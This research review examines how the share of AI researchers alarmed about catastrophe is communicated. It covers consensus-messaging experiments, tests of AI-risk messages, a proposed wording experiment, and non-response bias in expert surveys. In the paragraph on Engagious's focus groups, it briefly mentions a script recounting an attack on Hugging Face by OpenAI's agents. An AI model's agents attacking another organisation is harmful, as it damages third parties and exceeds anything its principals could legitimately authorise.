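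### Why a third may not work like 97%

One argument against applying these results to AI researchers is that consensus messages may work by leading people to side with the majority. Kerr and Wilson describe a rule of thumb that consensus implies correctness. According to *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, people may follow a majority in order to conform or because they treat its opinion as evidence about the facts. Either tendency should lead a reader of "a third of researchers are alarmed" to side with the other two thirds, so the message would reassure them.

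One reply is that the other two thirds have not endorsed the opposite view. Among the Czech doctors, for example, 11% did not say that they trusted the vaccines, but 9% answered that they didn't know and only 2% said that they distrusted them. The AI researchers below the 10% cut-off are similarly mixed, though a reader who sees only the headline can't know that.

The aeroplane comparison relies on another reply, that people needn't follow the majority when judging a danger. But van der Linden and colleagues used only a 97% majority in their bridge messages, so they did not test whether people heed a minority's warning.

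The two kinds of message also differ in content. Landrum and Slater, who study consensus messages, say that these usually contain a percentage, sometimes a type of scientist, and a claim on which the scientists agree. They suggest that the percentage is there mainly to tell the public simply how certain the claim is. This works reasonably well with 97%, because near-unanimity among experts is a sign that a claim is well established.

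Unlike a consensus message, "38% of AI researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance" includes a second number, the 10% cut-off, which expresses the researchers' uncertainty. Readers used to consensus messages may be especially likely to mistake the 38% for the probability of disaster, which would make the message more frightening than the survey results. Readers who instead followed the majority of researchers would find it more reassuring than the results.

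Kerr and Wilson found that students moved almost exactly as far towards 63% as towards 97%, so people don't seem to need near-unanimity to revise their estimate of what experts think. This still supports the comparison and the use of the formula for a third, at least for the perceived share. It doesn't justify assuming that readers' own worry will follow, since the students who learned that only 63% of climate scientists agreed believed in climate change as firmly as everyone else.

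## Tests of AI-risk messages that cite experts

Research groups and campaigners have tested messages about AI catastrophe on the public since 2023. Many of the messages cite experts, but the tests compared whole arguments, topics or speakers rather than different ways of wording the same share of alarmed experts.

### An expert estimate below the public's own

Only one of these tests gave some people an argument from expert opinion and others a different argument. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll of about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 people in the main one. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or become substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the chance again. Ten of the arguments were real, and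 the eleventh was a control that claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

In the main round, 20% of people (roughly 100) raised their estimate, 15% (roughly 75) lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap this large between the number who raised their estimate and the number who lowered it about one time in 15.

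In a poll on arguments that AI is an existential risk, the argument from expert opinion did worst, below even the one about music. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* states this argument as the median members of several expert groups "frequently put substantial credence (e.g. 0.4% to 5%)" on extinction or similar disempowerment. A commenter on the poll quotes only the 5%, so participants may have read a slightly different version.

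Another reader, commenting on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, offered an explanation. The argument told most participants that experts were less worried than the participants themselves were. Before reading anything, participants gave a median of 11% and a mean of 24%, so most were already above the 5% that the argument called substantial. By the formula from the consensus experiments, someone who starts at 24%, hears 5% and closes a fifth of the gap ends at about 20%.

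The poll is too small to confirm this. If AI Impacts divided people evenly, about 45 read each argument and only about 16 of those people changed their answer, so the ranking of the arguments may be largely due to chance. People may also have discounted the source. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* reports that Americans view AI scientists less favourably than scientists in general and that their views did not improve between 2024 and 2025.

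Other polls also found that the public gives higher numbers than researchers do. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, polled 2,407 American adults for Rethink Priorities in June 2023. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 15% and the mean was 26%, while the researchers' median on ESPAI's broad version that year was 5%. But two months earlier, when Rethink Priorities offered people words instead of numbers, an estimated 66% of the public thought extinction "not at all likely". People who write 15% may not be very worried, but researchers' typical probability will still look low to them when a message quotes it.

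### A statement without its signatories

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it. Elsey and Moss ran their poll mainly to test this statement, and they estimate that 59% of American adults agreed with it and 26% disagreed. They describe showing people the statement but don't mention telling them who had signed it, so the 59% measures support for the claim rather than the influence of experts.

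Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that 23.4% of those who disagreed rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, while many thought other threats were more imminent. Knowing what share of researchers are alarmed might weaken the first objection, but it doesn't address the second.

Agreement with the same sentence has varied widely elsewhere. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites 70% among American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% among Harvard undergraduates in 2024, and reports 93% among the event's own audience before the talk began. Since the sentence didn't change, the differences come from who answered, when, and how the pollsters asked. Comparing one poll that used "a third" with another that used "33%" would therefore reveal little about the effect of the wording, so experimenters have to assign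 the wordings at random within one sample.

### Named speakers

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns for awareness of extinction risks, tested real news items, including a video of Elon Musk and a CNN report about Stephen Hawking's warning. Its *Paper Summary* covers ten surveys of 50 American or Dutch adults each. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, watched or read one item, and estimated it again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

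One reader of the study credited the CNN report's strong results to Hawking's reputation as a genius. Another thought that James Barrat, who also speaks in it, was an excellent speaker. The data can't show whether either was right, because the items differed in speaker, length, outlet and argument at once. A follow-up test, *AI x-risk in the news*, has the same problem. Awareness rose for 52% of people who saw an item from The Economist and for about 30% of those who saw one from Fox News. *AI x-risk in the news* suggests that trust in the outlet may explain the gap.

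Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a co-author of the study, argued in person at the Harvard event that advanced AI could cause extinction. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people raising their estimate and six lowering it. Newcomers moved most, with nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raising their estimate and none lowering it. Among ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

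Neither the Observatory study nor the Harvard study had a control group. Participants answered the same question before and after a warning, and some may have raised their answer because they guessed the organisers expected it. In AI Impacts' poll, the argument about music raised people's answers more than two of the real arguments did, so a before-and-after change is weak evidence that an argument persuaded people.

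Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on the most recent test, a set of focus groups that the messaging firm held in July and August 2026, using dials to record people's reactions to a script. The first script argued that people should worry because Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had issued warnings. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and found it much more persuasive. But the firm gives no group sizes and also changed other parts of the script. All three men run AI companies, so the result may not apply to researchers in general.

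### Catastrophe against other messages

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and the least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time.

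In a test by Trippenbach and colleagues, messages about jobs scored highest and messages about existential risk lowest. Within the themes of jobs and children, messages that described a risk did better than appeals to consensus. The method only ranks messages against one another, so even the lowest-scoring theme could move people more than no message. The outcome measured was willingness to act, which even climate messages citing near-unanimous experts barely affect.

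The largest randomised test suggests that warnings of catastrophe have some effect on belief. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group saw five headlines, with their opening lines, about catastrophic risk, another saw five about present harms, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. The headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

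### What nobody has varied

| Test | What differed between groups | Size of the alarmed group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts | The argument | Left out; the expert argument gave a typical probability |
| Elsey and Moss | Only the order of questions and answers | Left out |
| Existential Risk Observatory | The news item | Not varied separately from the rest of the item |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Nothing; one audience answered twice | Not varied |
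| Engagious | The script, between rounds | Not varied; the first script cited three named people |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Theme and tactic | Not varied; consensus was one tactic among several |
| Hoes and Gilardi | The topic of the headlines | Not varied |

Searches of preprint servers, the medical database PubMed and the open web, using several search phrasings, found no experiment that showed the public different ways of stating the share of AI researchers who are alarmed. The searches did not cover news archives, and a campaign or newspaper may have run such a test without publishing it.

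### The missing experiment

An experiment on wording needs a share that all the wordings describe accurately. None of ESPAI's published shares equals one in three, so experimenters could invent a survey in which 100 of 300 researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, and tell participants afterwards that it was fictional.

Each participant would read a short article with one of eight openings. Four openings would refer to the alarmed third and end with "put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more", and four would refer to the other two thirds and end with "put the chance of catastrophe below 10%".

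| Format | Names the alarmed third | Names the other two thirds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word | "Some researchers..." | "Most researchers..." |
| Percentage | "33% of researchers..." | "67% of researchers..." |
| Count per hundred | "33 in 100 researchers..." | "67 in 100 researchers..." |
| Small ratio | "One in three researchers..." | "Two in three researchers..." |

The rest of the article would be identical in all eight versions, and a ninth group would read it with no share stated. The design can also test whether starting a ratio with "one" makes the share seem larger. If it does, "one in three" should seem larger than "33%", while "two in three" should seem no larger than "67%".

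Several days before participants read the message, experimenters should ask them to guess what percentage of AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, and to give their own estimate of that chance. The delay is meant to keep the guessing from adding to their surprise at the message. After reading, participants would answer both questions again and rate their worry. Experimenters could then compare each participant's answers, since averages alone could hide low guesses rising while high ones fall.

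### How many people it needs

For a comparison of two groups, the standard calculation is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 16 ÷ d²

where n is the number of people in each group and d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

The average effect in attribute-framing research is d = 0.26. Detecting an effect of that size with 80% power takes about 237 people per group (16 ÷ 0.26²). In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, the standard deviation of people's guesses about a percentage was 25 to 29 points, so a d of 0.26 would shift the perceived share by about seven points.

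The sample size depends on which effect the experimenters want to test. To measure the average effect of naming one group or the other, they can pool the four formats and need only 60 people per version. To measure that effect within each format, they need 237 per version. To show that the effect exists in one format and not in another, they have to compare two differences, each with its own error, which doubles the requirement to 32 ÷ d², or about 474 per version.

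| What the experiment should detect | Total for eight versions if d = 0.26 | Total if d = 0.13 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average effect of naming one group or the other | 480 | 1,900 |
| The same effect within each format | 1,900 | 7,600 |
| An effect in one format that is absent in another | 3,800 | 15,200 |

The right-hand column is the safer guide, because these readers would have to form an opinion about AI from a fact about researchers. In Hoes and Gilardi's study, five headlines about catastrophe raised ratings by a quarter of a point compared with no headlines, and rewording one sentence should have a smaller effect.

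Researchers often assume an effect larger than d = 0.26 when they plan a study. *How risk communication affects public trust in government*, an experiment on stories about genetically modified food, assumed a conventional "medium" effect and set its minimum sample at 159 people. A two-group study planned for a medium effect (d = 0.5) would have less than a third of the people needed to detect one of 0.26.

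Using the answers collected in advance would reduce the number of people the experiment needs. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of r, that number is multiplied by 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.5 would cut it from 3,800 to 2,850.

Even the larger samples are affordable. Elsey and Moss paid £0.60 per person for a four-minute survey. At that rate, two short surveys of 3,800 people would cost about £4,600 in payments to participants, and two of 15,200 people would cost about £18,200.

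## What a low response rate does to the share

Most people invited to take a survey of AI researchers never reply, so "half of AI researchers" usually means half of those who did. In ESPAI's 2024 round, 51% of respondents gave extinction or something similar at least a 10% chance, but about nine in ten of the people AI Impacts wrote to had not responded.

The *response rate* is the fraction of invited people who answered. *Non-response bias* is the error caused when those who did not answer differ from those who did. A low response rate allows for this bias but does not show that it exists.

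### How many people answered

The table includes a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues compare with their own.

| Survey | Invited or eligible | Answered | Response rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESPAI 2022 | About 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| ESPAI 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
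| Language-processing survey, 2022 | 6,323 | 327 | 5% |
| University College London, 2024 | Roughly 100,000 | 4,260 | 4% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2025 | 826 | 163 | 20% |

ESPAI's first round, in 2016, had a somewhat higher response rate than the 2023 round, according to AI Impacts. The 4% for University College London also comes from AI Impacts, and the 100,000 is inferred from that rate.

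The response rate depends on who counts as invited. In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to 20,066 addresses, of which 1,607 failed. The response rate was 15% without the failed addresses and 14% with them. In 2024, AI Impacts dropped 472 replies from people it had invited by mistake. Some of the people who never replied were presumably invited by mistake too, so the response rate among those it meant to invite is uncertain, but it was at least 8%.

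People often confuse the response rate with other measures of a survey's quality, such as sample size. The University College London survey has the largest sample in the table and the lowest response rate. The 2024 sample was 1,580 people, of whom 1,489 answered a question about extinction. If they were a random sample of the field, the margin of error on the 51% would be about 2.5 points either way. That margin covers only chance in sampling, not differences between people who replied and people who didn't. Coverage is also separate from the response rate, because a survey can get answers from everyone on its list and still mislead if the list leaves out people whose views differ.

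### From 51% to almost anything

Suppose 1,000 researchers receive a survey invitation, 100 answer, and 51 of those are alarmed. From the answers alone, the share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 5.1%, if none of the other 900 are alarmed, to 95.1%, if all of them are.

Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the people who didn't reply:

share among all invited = *r* × (share among respondents) + (1 − *r*) × (share among non-respondents)

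Suppose a survey has a 10% response rate and 51% of respondents are alarmed. If non-respondents are 20 points less likely to be alarmed, their share is 31%, and the share among everyone surveyed is 0.1 × 51% + 0.9 × 31% = 33%. The wording would then change from "half of AI researchers" to "a third".

For a gap of 20 points, alarmed researchers would have to be about twice as likely to reply as the others. Of the 1,000 people invited, 330 would be alarmed, and 51 of them (15%) would have answered. Of the 670 who were not alarmed, 49 (7%) would have answered. The table shows how other ratios would change the 51%.

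| Alarmed researchers' chance of replying, compared with others' | Share alarmed among non-respondents | Share alarmed among all invited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two thirds as high | 62% | 61% |
| The same | 51% | 51% |
| 1.5 times as high | 40% | 41% |
| Twice as high | 32% | 34% |
| Three times as high | 23% | 26% |

### Why the rate does not give the bias

Rearranging the formula gives a bias of (1 − *r*) multiplied by the gap between respondents and non-respondents. A survey with a 60% response rate and a gap of 20 points is wrong by 8 points, while one with a 10% response rate and a gap of 2 points is wrong by 1.8. The second survey has less bias because its gap is much smaller, so a reader can't judge the bias from the response rate alone.

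Statisticians have measured nonresponse bias in surveys where they had information about the people who didn't answer, for example from administrative records. Groves and Peytcheva (2008) pooled 59 such studies and found that the response rate alone was a poor predictor of bias. Much of the variation in bias was between estimates from the same survey, which share one response rate.

In the 2023 ESPAI survey, women made up around one in ten of the researchers invited but replied at about 66% of the overall rate. They would therefore be about 6.6% of respondents instead of 10%, which would greatly understate the share of AI researchers who are women. If women were 10 percentage points less likely than men to be alarmed, the same imbalance would raise the alarmed share by only about a third of a point.

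### The claim about half of AI researchers

Melanie Mitchell fact-checked Harris, Raskin and Harari's aeroplane comparison in 2023. The "half" in that comparison was about 81 of the 162 people who answered the 2022 question about losing control of AI, or roughly 2% of the researchers AI Impacts had invited.

Respondents were assigned the question at random, so those 162 can represent all 738, with a margin of error of about eight points. The 2023 round asked 661 people the same question, and 51.4% gave a probability of at least 10%. Mitchell was right that the claim rested on few answers, but the larger 2023 sample gave a similar result.

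Repeating the survey doesn't correct for the 83% who didn't reply in 2022, since the same kinds of people may have stayed away both times. Also, only 73% of the 2022 respondents finished the survey, compared with 95% in 2023. If everyone who gave up did so before reaching the question, and none of them were alarmed, the alarmed share would fall from half to about 36%.

Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* refers readers to Mitchell's fact-check, but its title goes too far. Because the response rate was low, we can't be sure whether half of AI researchers hold this view.

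### Do sceptics stay away?

The sharpest dispute about non-response is in the comments under Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. A commenter called lilly argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI were less likely to open the survey, and that this couldn't be ruled out with a 15% response rate. The commenter also noted that leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60% or 65%.

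A 60% response rate would narrow the range of possible true shares. If 51% of respondents were alarmed, the share among everyone surveyed would have to be between 31% and 71%. The journals' rule is a precaution against large differences between respondents and nonrespondents, so a survey that doesn't meet it may still be accurate.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied with an estimate of how large the bias could be. He calculated that if alarmed researchers were three times as likely to answer, an observed 40% would mean a true figure of about 20%. He thought a threefold difference implausible because the invitation described the survey as being about progress in AI. Response rates differed by at most about 1.5 times between groups such as senior and junior authors, so he guessed that the true figure was between 30% and 50%. Applying the same ratio to the 51% from 2024 gives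 a range of 41% to 61%.

Christiano's reasoning is a sensible starting point, but his comparison covers only traits that AI Impacts could look up. Opinion might affect who replies more than seniority does, though Grace and her colleagues have offered several reasons to think it doesn't.

#### The vague invitation

The 2023 email described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. But it linked to earlier surveys and named some of the organisers and their institutions, so a recipient could have guessed that the survey would cover risk. Grace tried different logos and affiliations in 2022 and saw no systematic effect on replies, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

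The vagueness should keep out people who answer only because they fear extinction, but people who enjoy thinking about the future of AI may still be keener to reply. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about the subject gave higher chances of extremely bad outcomes.

AI Impacts answers this by looking only at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median answer to the extinction questions was also 5%. That is good evidence for the median but weaker evidence for the alarmed share, because two groups could both have a median of 5% even if 30% of one and 49% of the other gave at least 10%. The 2023 data are public, so anyone could work out the share for the less interested respondents.

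#### Payment

AI Impacts offered respondents $50 for a survey that took a median of 16 minutes. It first tested the offer by promising payment to about 1,000 people and nothing to about 1,000 others, and the paid group replied at a substantially higher rate. Money gives people without strong opinions a reason to take part, so it should reduce the bias. As Christiano noted, it may also attract more academics and junior staff, who earn less.

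Lilly suggested paying $100 to a smaller random sample. Grace replied that she had tried $100 the year before and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". Lilly doubted that the fall was statistically significant. Either way, paying more seems to raise the response rate only up to a point, and well-paid researchers may not find $100 much more tempting than $50.

The pilot also allows a direct test for bias. If alarmed researchers are the most eager to reply, those who answered without payment should be more alarmed than those who answered for $50. But if 100 people in each group answered, the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 points, so only a very large bias would show up.

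#### Drop-out and question variants

Few respondents skipped the extinction questions in 2023, though some critics believed many had. About 95% answered one of the three direct questions, and 97% answered the general one. The number of answers to each version looks low because AI Impacts showed each person only some of the questions.

Grace's point that four versions gave similar medians also addresses the complaint about small numbers, but it doesn't address non-response, because people who ignored the invitation answered none of the versions.

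Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. They could see up to three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction, so most may have left for reasons unrelated to it. Some could still have been sceptics who disliked the questions.

#### How far could these effects go?

AI Impacts concedes that researchers who work on AI safety are probably more likely to respond, but only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. It also accepts that some people refuse because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that this might explain about 10% of refusals, but Grace considers that unlikely.

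The table takes each of these concerns to its extreme and recalculates the alarmed share for 2023.

| Extreme assumption | General question (38%) | Control version (51.4%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone who skipped the question was unalarmed | 37% | 49% |
| Everyone who opened the survey and left was unalarmed | 32% | 44% |
| Everyone with a particular interest was alarmed, and none of them should count | 31% | 46% |
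| A tenth of non-respondents refused because of their opinions, and all of them were unalarmed | 35% | 47% |

No single assumption lowers either share by more than eight points. Applying all four at once would lower the shares from 51.4% to about a third and from 38% to just under a quarter. That test is harsh because it would count some people twice and each assumption is unlikely to be fully true.

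The table leaves out the main uncertainty, which is whether opinions influenced who opened the survey. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses in 2023, more than 15,000 never opened it, and none of these checks would detect such an effect. Sceptics do take part in large numbers, though. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the 25th percentile of the December 2024 answers as 1%, so about a quarter of respondents put the chance at 1% or less.

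A falling response rate could also distort comparisons between years. If alarmed researchers are the most willing to reply, a drop from 15% to 10% could raise the alarmed share even if nobody changed their mind. The like-for-like rise between 2023 and 2024 was only three to seven points, so this effect could explain it. The earlier rounds don't fit the pattern, though. Between 2022 and 2023 the response rate fell slightly, but the alarmed share on the general question also fell, from 48% to 38%.

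### Two researchers who declined

Thomas Dietterich and Margaret Mitchell told Scientific American why they had not taken the 2023 survey. Margaret Mitchell is an AI ethics researcher and was not involved in Melanie Mitchell's fact-check.

Dietterich read the questions and declined because he thought they came from the perspective of people who expect AI to cause a disaster. If many sceptics did the same, the alarmed share would be too high. One of his complaints was that some questions required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. A researcher who gives that a 50% chance, and a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it happens, puts the overall chance by that route at only 5% but counts as alarmed on the general question.

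The objection is sound for that question, but it doesn't explain the high shares, because the three direct questions don't contain that assumption and got higher answers. Dietterich also wanted researchers to do careful risk analysis instead of guessing. A perfect response rate would not resolve that second objection, which is about how much weight the answers deserve.

Margaret Mitchell doesn't answer emails from strangers who ask her to do more work. Refusals like hers bias the share only if busy people hold different views. She suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply, and AI Impacts found that researchers with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average. But 59.0% of these highly cited respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 57.8% of all respondents, so correcting for citations would barely change the share.

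Experience matters more. Among respondents who had worked in their field for at least 20 years, the figure was 48.0%. If they made up 10% of respondents but should have made up 20%, correcting for that would lower the overall share by about one point.

### People who never got an invitation

AI Impacts found addresses for 92% of the authors on its 2023 list, so missing addresses excluded few people. The larger gaps come from how it drew up the list, which probably included too few staff from the leading AI companies, as Portfolio mentions. Margaret Mitchell objected that the list also omitted FAccT and AIES, two leading conferences on AI and ethics.

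These gaps could push the share in either direction. Suppose company staff made up 5% of the field, the survey missed all of them, and the share alarmed was 30 percentage points higher among them than among everyone else. Including them would raise the overall share by 1.5 points. Their absence barely affects an estimate of what the typical researcher thinks, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to hear from the people building the most capable systems. More replies from the existing list would not fix that.

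### The surveys that find little concern

People who doubt the alarming results often cite the University College London survey, in which about 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry. Its response rate was 4%, less than half of ESPAI's lowest. AI Impacts, which runs ESPAI, says the UCL organisers apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys and don't appear to have reported any attempt to measure non-response bias. AI Impacts has an interest in making its own survey look better, but anyone who dismisses ESPAI for its response rate has even more reason to distrust the UCL survey.

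Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of the respondents in that survey thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater. If non-respondents were 20 points less likely to choose "more benefits", the 54% would fall to about 35%, which is no longer a majority. As with ESPAI, there is no evidence of such a gap.

The language-processing survey has similar problems, since its 327 respondents were about 5% of those eligible. Of the respondents, 36% found a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war plausible and 64% disagreed. Campaigners and sceptics who quote these figures are relying on equally thin evidence.

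ESPAI's defenders should take Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey more seriously than any other that found less alarm. It had a 20% response rate and drew on authors from the same two conferences as ESPAI's 2022 round. Respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a median chance of 2%, whereas ESPAI's median was 5% in both 2016 and 2022. The response rates are too close to explain the gap. Opinion may have dipped and then recovered, or the two teams may have attracted different people or led up to the question differently.

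The Delphi study, whose results sound more alarming, needs the same scrutiny. Its 20% response rate covers only the 826 people invited through channels the organisers could track. Of its 272 experts, 109 came through other channels, where the response rate is unknown, and 21% of the panel did not complete all three rounds. The organisers also defined an expert as someone with substantial knowledge or experience of the harms associated with AI. People who choose to work on harms may well see more danger than other researchers do, and a full response would not change that.

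## How readers react to response rates and caveats

A newspaper could report the 2024 ESPAI result along with its main weakness: "51% of the researchers who replied gave extinction or something similar at least a 10% chance, but only about 10% of those invited replied." Readers then have to decide how much less to trust the 51%. Most experiments on such decisions have used public opinion polls or official statistics, not surveys of experts.

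### Margins of error and response rates

A margin of error covers only chance in sampling. If the people who didn't reply think differently from those who did, the survey result could be off by more than that, especially when the response rate is low.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, distinguish *direct uncertainty* about the number itself, usually given as a range, from *indirect uncertainty* about the evidence behind it, usually given as caveats. By this distinction, a margin of error expresses direct uncertainty, and a low response rate is a reason for indirect uncertainty.

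Reporting only the margin of error can mislead, because the margin shrinks as more people answer, no matter how many ignored the invitation. Only 4% of the people invited to the University College London survey replied, yet its margin of at most 1.5 points makes it look more reliable than ESPAI's 51%, which has a margin of about 2.5 points.

The 2.5-point margin also makes the 51% look more certain than it is, since non-response could move the share much further. Election polls, which can be checked against the vote, show a similar problem. Their typical error is about 3.5 points, roughly twice what most published margins imply.

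### Which details change trust

Stadtmüller, Silber and Beuthner (2022), in *What Influences Trust in Survey Results?*, asked 3,313 members of an online panel to each read four descriptions of a made-up survey about tax allowances for commuters and rate their trust in its results. The descriptions varied in the survey's result, sponsor and sample size, and in whether they called the sample "representative" or mentioned random selection. Differences between respondents affected trust much more than any of these details. Larger samples and the word "representative" still raised trust, and methodological details mattered more to better-educated people.

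Stefkovics and Kmetty (2025), in *Trust in Survey Results*, repeated the experiment with 877 Americans and 884 Hungarians. Half of each group read about commuters and half about whether immigration is good for the economy. The table gives the change in trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Detail in the description | US, commuters | Hungary, commuters | US, immigration | Hungary, immigration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
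| 1,000 respondents instead of 100 | +0.69 | +0.24 | +0.55 | +0.29 |
| 10,000 respondents instead of 100 | +1.17 | +0.40 | +0.97 | +0.44 |
| "Representative" | +0.04 | +0.09 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| Random selection | +0.15 | −0.05 | +0.11 | +0.14 |

People were right to give the second tenfold increase in sample size less credit than the first, since the first cut the margin of error from about ten points to three and the second from three to one. But sample size is a poor guide to non-response bias. If readers of AI surveys also judge by sample size, they will trust the London survey most.

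Neither team varied the response rate. Stefkovics and Kmetty's own survey had a low response rate, with only 977 of the 11,091 Hungarians they invited starting it. This harms an experiment less than it harms a poll, because random assignment makes the groups comparable whoever takes part. But people who ignored the invitation might have reacted differently.

### Liking the result

In the American immigration survey, people whose own view matched the result trusted it about 1.4 points more, while a sample a hundred times larger raised trust by less than one point.

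Other experiments also found that people rate polls as more credible when the majority agrees with them. Kuru, Pasek and Traugott (2017), in *Motivated Reasoning in the Perceived Credibility of Public Opinion Polls*, showed 1,211 American adults poll reports on gun control or abortion, varying which side had the majority, whether Fox News or MSNBC reported the poll, and whether the report gave extensive methodological details or none. People's existing attitudes had the largest effect on how credible they found the poll. The news channel made no significant difference, and the evidence on methodological details was mixed. Madson and Hillygus (2020) found the same tendency in two studies, using polls on candidates and on policies.

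People favour polls that confirm their beliefs, but they can also take the quality of the methods into account. Stefkovics and Kmetty found that people favoured immigration polls whose results they agreed with, but that sample size still mattered. Kuru, Pasek and Traugott's *When polls disagree* (2020) found that education helped people to recognise the better polls. Less educated people became less biased towards their own candidate when the polls they saw differed in quality, which suggests that methodological details are easier to use when there is another poll to compare. Traugott's conclusion in the press release on that study, *Voters agree with polls that favor their candidates*, from the University of Michigan's Institute for Social Research, is therefore too strong. It says that people assess polls by whether the results confirm their beliefs rather than by the quality of the methods.

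### The experiments that varied participation

Holbrook, Lavrakas and colleagues (2025), in *Using Experimental Vignettes in Telephone Surveys*, analysed three experiments from 1997 to 2000 that varied participation. Interviewers telephoned 2,098 people in Ohio and described an imaginary poll. In one experiment, the poll found that either 65% or 35% of Ohioans favoured a ban on handgun sales, and either 70% or 30% of the people sampled had taken part. The others, on school vouchers and the state lottery, used participation rates of 80% or 20% and 55% or 45%. People then rated the poll's accuracy and said whether elected officials should consider its results.

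Holbrook and colleagues combined participation rate, sample size, sponsor, polling organisation and recruitment method into one index of quality. On average, moving from the worst poll to the best changed perceived accuracy by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Agreeing with the result raised perceived accuracy by 0.04 and increased the share of people who wanted officials to consider the poll from roughly 54% to 64%.

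A poll's quality mattered to people with a four-year degree, and most of all to those who heard a result they disagreed with before hearing about the methods. For these 133 people, the best possible poll would score 0.33 higher than the worst on accuracy. When similar people heard the methods first, quality had no clear effect. An unwelcome result apparently makes educated people listen for flaws. They also gave better polls more credit, so they weren't simply looking for an excuse to reject the poll. These conclusions rest on a small group.

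The results are weak evidence of how readers react to "only 10% replied", because the index does not separate participation from the other features and the lowest rate in any description was 20%, twice ESPAI's in 2024. Response rates in surveys of AI researchers range from 4% to 20%, whereas the Ohio surveys had rates of 40% to 50%. Without that comparison, a reader may take 10% as a sign of an unusually bad survey.

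People who had just rated a poll's accuracy were less likely to want officials to consider it (roughly 55%, compared with 63% of those who answered the questions in the other order). Holbrook and colleagues suggest that the accuracy question reminded people that polls can be wrong. The effect did not detectably depend on the poll's quality, so the reminder seems to have lowered people's opinion of good and bad polls alike, and a general warning might do the same.

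More detail can also reduce trust. In *Public perceptions of pollsters in the United States*, Holbrook and colleagues describe an experiment by Johnson, Silber and Darling (2024). Americans in a national sample trusted a survey's findings less when they were given several facts about its methods. Johnson and colleagues suspected that the details drew attention to the survey's limitations.

### A range or a warning

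van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, compared two ways of admitting that a number is uncertain. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some people saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), or a sentence explaining that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

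The range did not significantly reduce trust in the number, which averaged 4.31 out of 7 compared with 4.52 for the estimate alone. The sentence reduced it to 3.51. Pooling four experiments with 4,249 people gave these effects, in standard deviations, compared with an estimate alone:

| Measure | Range | Verbal statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
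| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

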